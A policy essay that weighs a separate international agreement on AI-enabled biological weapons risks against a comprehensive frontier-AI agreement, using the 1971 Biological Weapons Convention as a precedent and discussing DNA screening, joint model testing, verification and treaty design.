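A biological agreement would separate one subject from much wider discussions. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They described the risks of frontier AI as "inherently global" and promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained the document was too weak. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a biological agreement could build on little in it beyond the promises of tests and alerts.

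UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That schedule is very ambitious, since the largest powers disagree about whether there should be international rules on the subject at all.

Amodei's proposals for American law are also comprehensive. In June 2026 he called for independent tests of powerful models and for government authority to block those that posed an unacceptable risk. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists the four risks Amodei wanted assessors to examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In November, Amodei added proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for evaluators inside the companies, government power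 to stop risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

The practical argument for a comprehensive agreement on general models is that the same evaluators could run biological tests alongside tests for other dangers, and a developer would not want separate inspectors for each. This argument does not apply to DNA suppliers or pathogen databases, which have nothing to do with cyberattacks or loss of control.

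### Who supports which approach

Few authors argue directly that governments should agree on biology first and leave the rest of frontier AI for later. Amodei comes closest, but he does not want to leave the rest for long. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements together with systems for verifying commitments and global standards for testing models. He presented the biological ban as something every country could support, so his argument is that it would be the easiest to agree on, whether or not biology is the greatest danger.

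Paxton also gives biological weapons priority. He urged Trump and Xi to begin work on AI at their September summit, especially where it concerns these weapons. He worries that if the United States shuts China out of a powerful technology, Chinese leaders may suspect the Americans of wanting it for weapons, including biological ones, and respond in kind. An agreement might reduce that suspicion, but only if each side could see some of what the other was doing.

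Bengio and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both made proposals that go beyond biology. Bengio asked the Security Council for international cooperation on catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and for the licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are.

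The governments were further apart than the experts. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted countries to write rules together and set up a global mechanism within the UN. China called for shared global governance, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Russian representative said each state should decide on its own controls (Shang and Tan, 2026, in Chinese for Xinhua). Russia, and perhaps the United States, might accept a rule on biological weapons that each government enforced at home, but they probably would not accept international inspectors.

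The American government's only proposal of its own on the subject is the AI verification system for the BWC that Trump announced in September 2025, which NTI welcomed. The system would use AI to check whether governments were complying with an existing treaty. It would not limit AI, and it could succeed without any AI company changing its models. It could still indirectly help an agreement on biological risks from AI, if governments learned to share the data the system would need.

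Some reformers would put AI on the BWC's agenda instead of writing a new agreement. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. Using the BWC would avoid creating a second forum, but its members decide by consensus and already have many disputes.

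Several people who want the United States and China to talk doubt that the two countries should negotiate limits at all. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects including biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, including the risk that models help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each side supported for its own reasons.

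Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and did not mention biological weapons. The agreement suggests that the two governments can agree on a narrow AI question while competing elsewhere. But they give up little by making a promise about their own armed forces, and it needs no new rules for companies, whereas most limits on biological risks from AI would require both governments to regulate their industries.

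Lewis is the most sceptical. He considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic because governments do not share a sense of danger like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis produced. In August he wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. He also thought China might join negotiations mainly to slow American progress, and that the UN had too many members to be a good place to begin.

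The Chinese government agreed to an AI dialogue a few weeks later, so Lewis was too pessimistic about talks. He may still be right about limits, since *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. His advice to keep companies from participating as equals with governments would be hard to follow completely, because negotiators would depend on companies for much of the evidence. Private companies hold the most capable models, run most of the tests and see the attempted misuse.

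## How far the 1971 precedent applies to AI

Six conditions made a separate biological treaty possible in 1971, and none of them holds completely for AI. The closest match is the low value of the weapon. Governments and companies have little use for models that help with biological attacks, but they greatly value the scientific skill that makes such help possible. The table's judgements on AI are inferences from the history, because people who write about an agreement on AI and biology mostly argue from current politics.

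| Condition | Biological weapons by 1971 | AI in late 2026 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| The holders saw little value in the weapon | American officials thought it slow and unreliable | True of help with attacks, but not of general skill in biology |
| A leading power had already given it up | The United States renounced the weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970 | Companies block some answers but keep the ability, and nobody can recall an open model |
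| Negotiators could mark the subject off | Living agents multiply, though toxins needed a political decision | Clear for DNA orders, unclear for general models |
| Weak verification was tolerable | A hidden stock would give little military advantage | Tolerable between governments, much less so against terrorists |
| A written promise covered the harder issue | Article IX promised further talks on chemical weapons | No equivalent yet, though one would be easy to write |
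| Two co-chairs could settle the text | The American and Soviet delegates agreed on one in about four months | The United States and China lead, but companies hold the models |

### The value of the weapon and of the skill behind it

Governments still have little reason to want biological weapons. Nathan Paxton of NTI notes that these weapons could be cheap and devastating but are slower and less predictable than others. Companies also have no obvious way to profit from helping attackers. Both would therefore give up almost nothing by promising not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

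Rules on what models can do would restrict more legitimate work, because a model that can explain why a vaccine experiment failed can probably also explain why an attempt to grow a pathogen failed. Safeguards already inconvenience legitimate users. According to an article on screening DNA orders in the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies such as Anthropic automatically switch users to weaker models, which made the article harder to research.

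In this respect, limits on AI models resemble the chemical weapons controls that negotiators separated from biological ones in 1971. Negotiators could not simply ban phosphorus, an ingredient of nerve gas, because industry needed it. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also produce them.

Because biological agents can also have peaceful uses, the BWC's drafters banned only those with no peaceful justification. Governments could take the same approach to AI-related activities that have few legitimate uses, such as selling dangerous DNA to customers who will not identify themselves. They could not apply it to AI's general ability in biology, which has many legitimate uses.

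### What would count as renunciation

Nixon could order the Army to destroy its stocks, but once other people have downloaded a model, the company that released it cannot delete their copies. AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell called open releases "irreversible" in a statement they drew up in London in April 2026 (Tsinghua AIR, 2026).

The safeguards on closed models are a weak form of renunciation. The company keeps the ability but refuses to share it, and can change its policy at any time. Similarly, parties to the Geneva Protocol promised not to use biological weapons but could still stockpile them.

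Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training is closer to what Nixon did, because the model is less likely to learn the information at all. The London scientists recommended this for open models, but they expected it only to slow the spread of the ability. Someone with the missing data could train the model on it later.

A renunciation comparable to Nixon's would have to cover future models. A leading developer, or a government on behalf of its companies, could promise not to release any open model that outside testers found would substantially help an attacker, whatever its competitors did. This promise would be harder to make than Nixon's because the United States thought the weapons it was giving up were useless, while a company that held back an open model might lose users to a competitor that released one.

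To look for the dangerous ability, testers would also have to study it, which would raise again the problem of defensive research that troubled Kissinger's officials. Other governments could check whether the promise was kept for released models, but not for models that a company used only internally.

### Toxins and the boundary of the subject

At a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants worried most about general models, which make expertise available to more people. Others worried about biological design tools, which could let experts do more harm. Because the two pose different risks, it is hard to apply one set of rules to both.

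Kissinger's plan to give up natural toxins but not synthetic ones drew the line in the wrong place. A rule that covered design tools but not chatbots would have a similar fault, because a user might get the same dangerous design from either. Nixon and the Geneva negotiators solved the problem by banning toxins however they were made. By analogy, an AI rule should depend on what a system can do, however its developers built it.

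Toxins were easier to ban broadly, though, because the United States had no pressing need for them. A broad rule on AI, by contrast, would cover software that biologists use every day.

Advocates of a narrow start also disagree on what it should include. A 2024 article in The Diplomat, about the AI talks that China and the United States were then planning, proposed beginning with models that could help terrorists build biological or chemical weapons. Diplomats had separated those two kinds of weapon in 1971. The London scientists grouped biological misuse with cyberattacks.

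### Whether weak verification would be enough

American officials accepted weak verification in 1971 because they thought a hidden Soviet stockpile would bring little military advantage. Part of that argument applies to DNA screening. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, in which neither side can safely act unless the other does too, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does what it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. Screening is its main example of the latter. If the United States screened DNA orders and China secretly did not, Americans would still be safer than if neither country did.

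Terrorists pose a different problem from governments, because they need only one careless supplier. According to ChinaTalk, firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, and China has about 34 per cent of the suppliers. A 20 per cent gap in screening would not change the balance between two governments, but it would leave an attacker many suppliers to choose from.

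Limits on the overall power of frontier models would be more like limits on nerve gas. A government that secretly broke the AI limits might gain a decisive lead, so its rivals would demand strict inspection. This is a good reason to separate the subjects, since governments could then make a biological agreement without first solving the harder problem of how to verify limits on overall power.

Investigators could still misread what they found. Paxton warns that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after misleading evidence from satellite images and soil samples. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American government alleged that the plant was making an ingredient of nerve gas. AI might help inspectors, but DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial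 Intelligence*, caution that a cheat could use it to find what a monitoring system would miss.

### The promise and the negotiators

A promise to keep negotiating on frontier AI would be easy to obtain if it required as little as Article IX. Even that article would have been weaker if the non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had not pressed for the reference to early agreement. If the United States and China negotiated alone, no other states would be there to press for stronger wording.

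The US and Chinese governments could draft a text together, as Leonard and Roshchin did, but they are at an early stage. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that their September summit produced no major breakthroughs. In 1971 the superpowers were bargaining over weapons that governments owned. AI, by contrast, came from private companies, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, which adds that both the US and China lack the bureaucracy to develop and carry out agreements on it.

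The number of companies is still manageable. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries and argues that agreeing on rules will become harder as the companies' commercial networks grow.

### The case for starting with biology

Both governments want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The first recommendation in the joint statement by NTI and CACDA was to prevent misuse by non-state groups. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both countries have an interest in cooperating on the risks from open models that help with biology. Governments would have less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than on the BWC, which mainly restricted what they could do to one another, because an AI agreement would also restrict what non-state groups could do to all of them.

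That shared interest has not so far made biology the easiest subject to negotiate. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, argued in May that military AI was the most tractable issue and that distrust over COVID-19 complicated talks on misuse. In November Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI. Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, said that competition between the two countries had no bearing on it. In 1968 Britain had good evidence that biological weapons would be easier to negotiate than chemical weapons. Advocates of starting with biology do not yet have comparable evidence for AI.

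Speed is a better argument for a separate agreement, particularly on DNA screening. Under ChinaTalk's plan, each government would require its own suppliers to screen orders, and the two governments would compare figures, such as the share of the market that screening covered. This would not require a treaty. ChinaTalk advises against using the BWC because that would bring in old disputes about inspection and cheating.

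This plan resembles Nixon's renunciation more than the treaty that followed. The plan could begin quickly, but a later government could reverse it. Separate national systems would also miss a customer who bought fragments from suppliers in several countries. ChinaTalk accepts that governments may eventually have to share information to detect such purchases.

A narrow start also has support in China. A scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, quoted by AI Safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises on AI risks.

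Joint testing could be the most useful legacy of an agreement on biological risks from AI. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, have already brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to improve tests of models' biological abilities. The BWC created no inspectorate, so the chemical negotiators had to design one from the beginning. By contrast, a body that tested AI models for biological risks could later test them for other dangers.

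Some of the methods of a biological agreement would not carry over to other AI risks. Measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory is very different from finding out whether a model would resist human control. But the evaluators would already have rules for obtaining unreleased models, protecting company secrets and reporting results, and such rules could take years to negotiate.

### The case against

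Roshchin's 1970 objection also applies to AI. Governments could sign an agreement on biological risks, claim to have dealt with the dangers of AI, and then resist wider limits. The 1963 test ban gives this argument some support, because public pressure eased once nuclear tests moved underground.

An agreement on biological risks from AI would probably relieve less public pressure than the test ban did, because it would not cover cyberattacks, the most immediate danger. In April the London scientists expected that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that states have, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. Cyberattacks would keep AI in the news whatever governments agreed about biology, much as gas remained a public issue after 1972.

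It is also unclear whether holding out for wider limits would achieve anything at present. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Critics who hold out would be withholding a biological agreement that he has shown little sign of wanting badly. Supporters of a joint treaty on biological and chemical weapons were in roughly the same position in 1970.

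False assurance is a more serious problem. In its plan for the evaluators' group, NTI (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, of its safeguards and of how much it improves human performance, and cautions that none of them directly measures biological risk. A government might still announce that a model had passed and was therefore safe. Screening could create the same false confidence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2026) warns in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening methods.

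Evaluators could reduce this danger by reporting exactly what they tried and how much access they had, without certifying the model as safe. The Soviet declarations of the 1980s, which nobody could check on site, show why access matters.

A weak agreement on biological risks from AI might also become the template for a wider one, as the BWC did for the Soviet bloc's 1972 draft treaty on chemical weapons. If the biological agreement let companies test their own models without outside checks, they would probably ask for the same arrangement on every other risk.

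Each side would also be tempted to choose rules that mainly restricted the other. Lewis recalls that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. An agreement that covered only closed models would favour China, whose companies mostly release open ones.

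The strongest objection to a biology-first agreement is that it could set a bad precedent, but this applies only if the agreement is weak. If governments could agree on outside testing of AI models for biological risks, the precedent would help the wider talks. If they could agree only on testing by the companies themselves, it might be better to require DNA screening and leave models out of the agreement.

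### Whether AI's pace changes the answer

The chemical weapons treaty did not come until 1993, but it still banned the kinds of weapons that had worried its supporters in 1972. A wider AI agreement that took 21 years would have to deal with a very different technology. The London scientists report that in two years, frontier AI systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

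This does not mean that governments should hold out for a single agreement on everything. The earlier illustrative figures were a 30 per cent chance each year of a narrow agreement and a 5 per cent chance of a comprehensive one. We can also assume that an agreement is useful only if it comes within five years.

| Approach | Chance of biological limits within five years | Chance of wider limits within five years |
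|---|---|---|
| One comprehensive agreement | 23% | 23% |
| Biology first, wider talks afterwards | 83% | 11% |
| Both sets of talks at once | At least 83% | 23% |

Negotiating biological limits first raises the chance of securing them by about 61 percentage points and lowers the chance of wider limits by about 12. The comprehensive agreement is therefore better only if wider limits are worth more than five times as much as biological ones. This threshold is the same whether the deadline is two years or twenty, because the gain and the loss change in proportion.

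The answer then depends on how much worse the other dangers are than the biological ones. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone may well judge them more than five times as bad, while someone who doubts it will put the ratio much lower. Holding both sets of talks at once avoids the loss from postponing the wider ones, provided that a biological agreement does not make governments less willing to accept wider limits and that they have enough officials for both. AI's pace is therefore a decisive argument against postponing the wider talks, but not against a separate biological agreement.

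### Lessons for the design of an agreement

The history suggests four provisions for a biological AI agreement, though each would have had limits in 1971. The most obvious is a deadline for the wider agreement, which Article IX lacked. A deadline alone would probably have changed little, because the superpowers disagreed about inspecting chemical weapons until 1987 and would have missed it. Mexico's proposed freeze on the most toxic chemicals was more promising, since it would have imposed a limit while the talks continued. The AI equivalent might be a duty to let outsiders test new frontier models for all major dangers until governments conclude a wider agreement. A government opposed to wider limits might reject such a duty, as the United States declined to support Mexico's freeze.

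Negotiators could also pressure governments by giving the biological agreement a fixed term. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that a fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedents. But developers who expected the limits to end could spend the term preparing to expand. Expiry would also remove biological protections that most governments want. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

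The agreement would also need to require reviews much more often than the BWC, which has them every five years. Finke suggests that states should be able to withdraw from limits on frontier AI at four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. Annual reviews would be a reasonable minimum for biological rules. But frequent meetings achieve little when a single party can block a decision, as the BWC's working group has found. A large majority of parties should be able to update the technical rules without a new treaty, as under the Montreal Protocol.

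No single state should be able to block an investigation. Governments have accepted this principle before. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological attack without the Security Council's approval, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Sverdlovsk shows that investigators need access as well as an end to the veto. For AI, the evidence would mostly be on company servers, so the agreement would have to require companies to keep records of serious incidents and show them to inspectors without waiting for their government's consent in each case. Companies would worry about revealing trade secrets, as chemical manufacturers did. Governments could hold practice inspections, as Britain did in 1990 and 1991, to find out how much inspectors need to see.

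The definition would be the hardest provision to write. The BWC's ban by purpose has kept up with new science, and a similar ban would work for a person who uses AI to plan an attack. It would work badly for a general model, which has no single purpose, so developers need rules based on what their models can do. Existing schemes differ on how to set such rules. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a Chinese framework that puts AI applications for designing pathogens in its highest risk tiers, while American companies set thresholds by how much a model would help novices or experts.

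An AI agreement could combine a ban based on purpose with technical lists, as the CWC did. It would ban any deliberate help with biological weapons, whatever the tool, and put the capability tests in an annex that the review body could change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much wider aims, also says technical details would go outside the main text. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

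The threshold should not become a safe harbour. Critics of the BWC protocol feared that fixed quantities of dangerous agents would become one. A model that scored just below the threshold on a biological test might look harmless, so the ban on deliberate help would have to apply to every model, whatever its score.
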